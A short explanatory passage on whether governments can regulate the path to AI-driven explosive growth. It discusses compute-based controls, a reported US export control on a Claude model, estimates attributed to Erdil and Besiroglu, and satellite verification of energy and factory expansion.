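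AI may be easier to control at first, because training the most capable systems takes enormous amounts of computing. Governments can also act quickly. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its release. But better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of a given level of ability. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the brain needs very little energy and data, so enforcing rules on computing might eventually require surveillance on a scale no government has attempted. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth (again, a probability of 10% to 33%), but they admit that there are few comparable historical cases.

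Factories may be easier to control than software. Inspectors could count mines and power stations by satellite, so countries that agreed to slow down could check on one another. Countries would also have a shared reason to agree before waste heat became dangerous. Without an agreement, a country that doubled its energy use again would keep all the extra output but bear only part of the warming.
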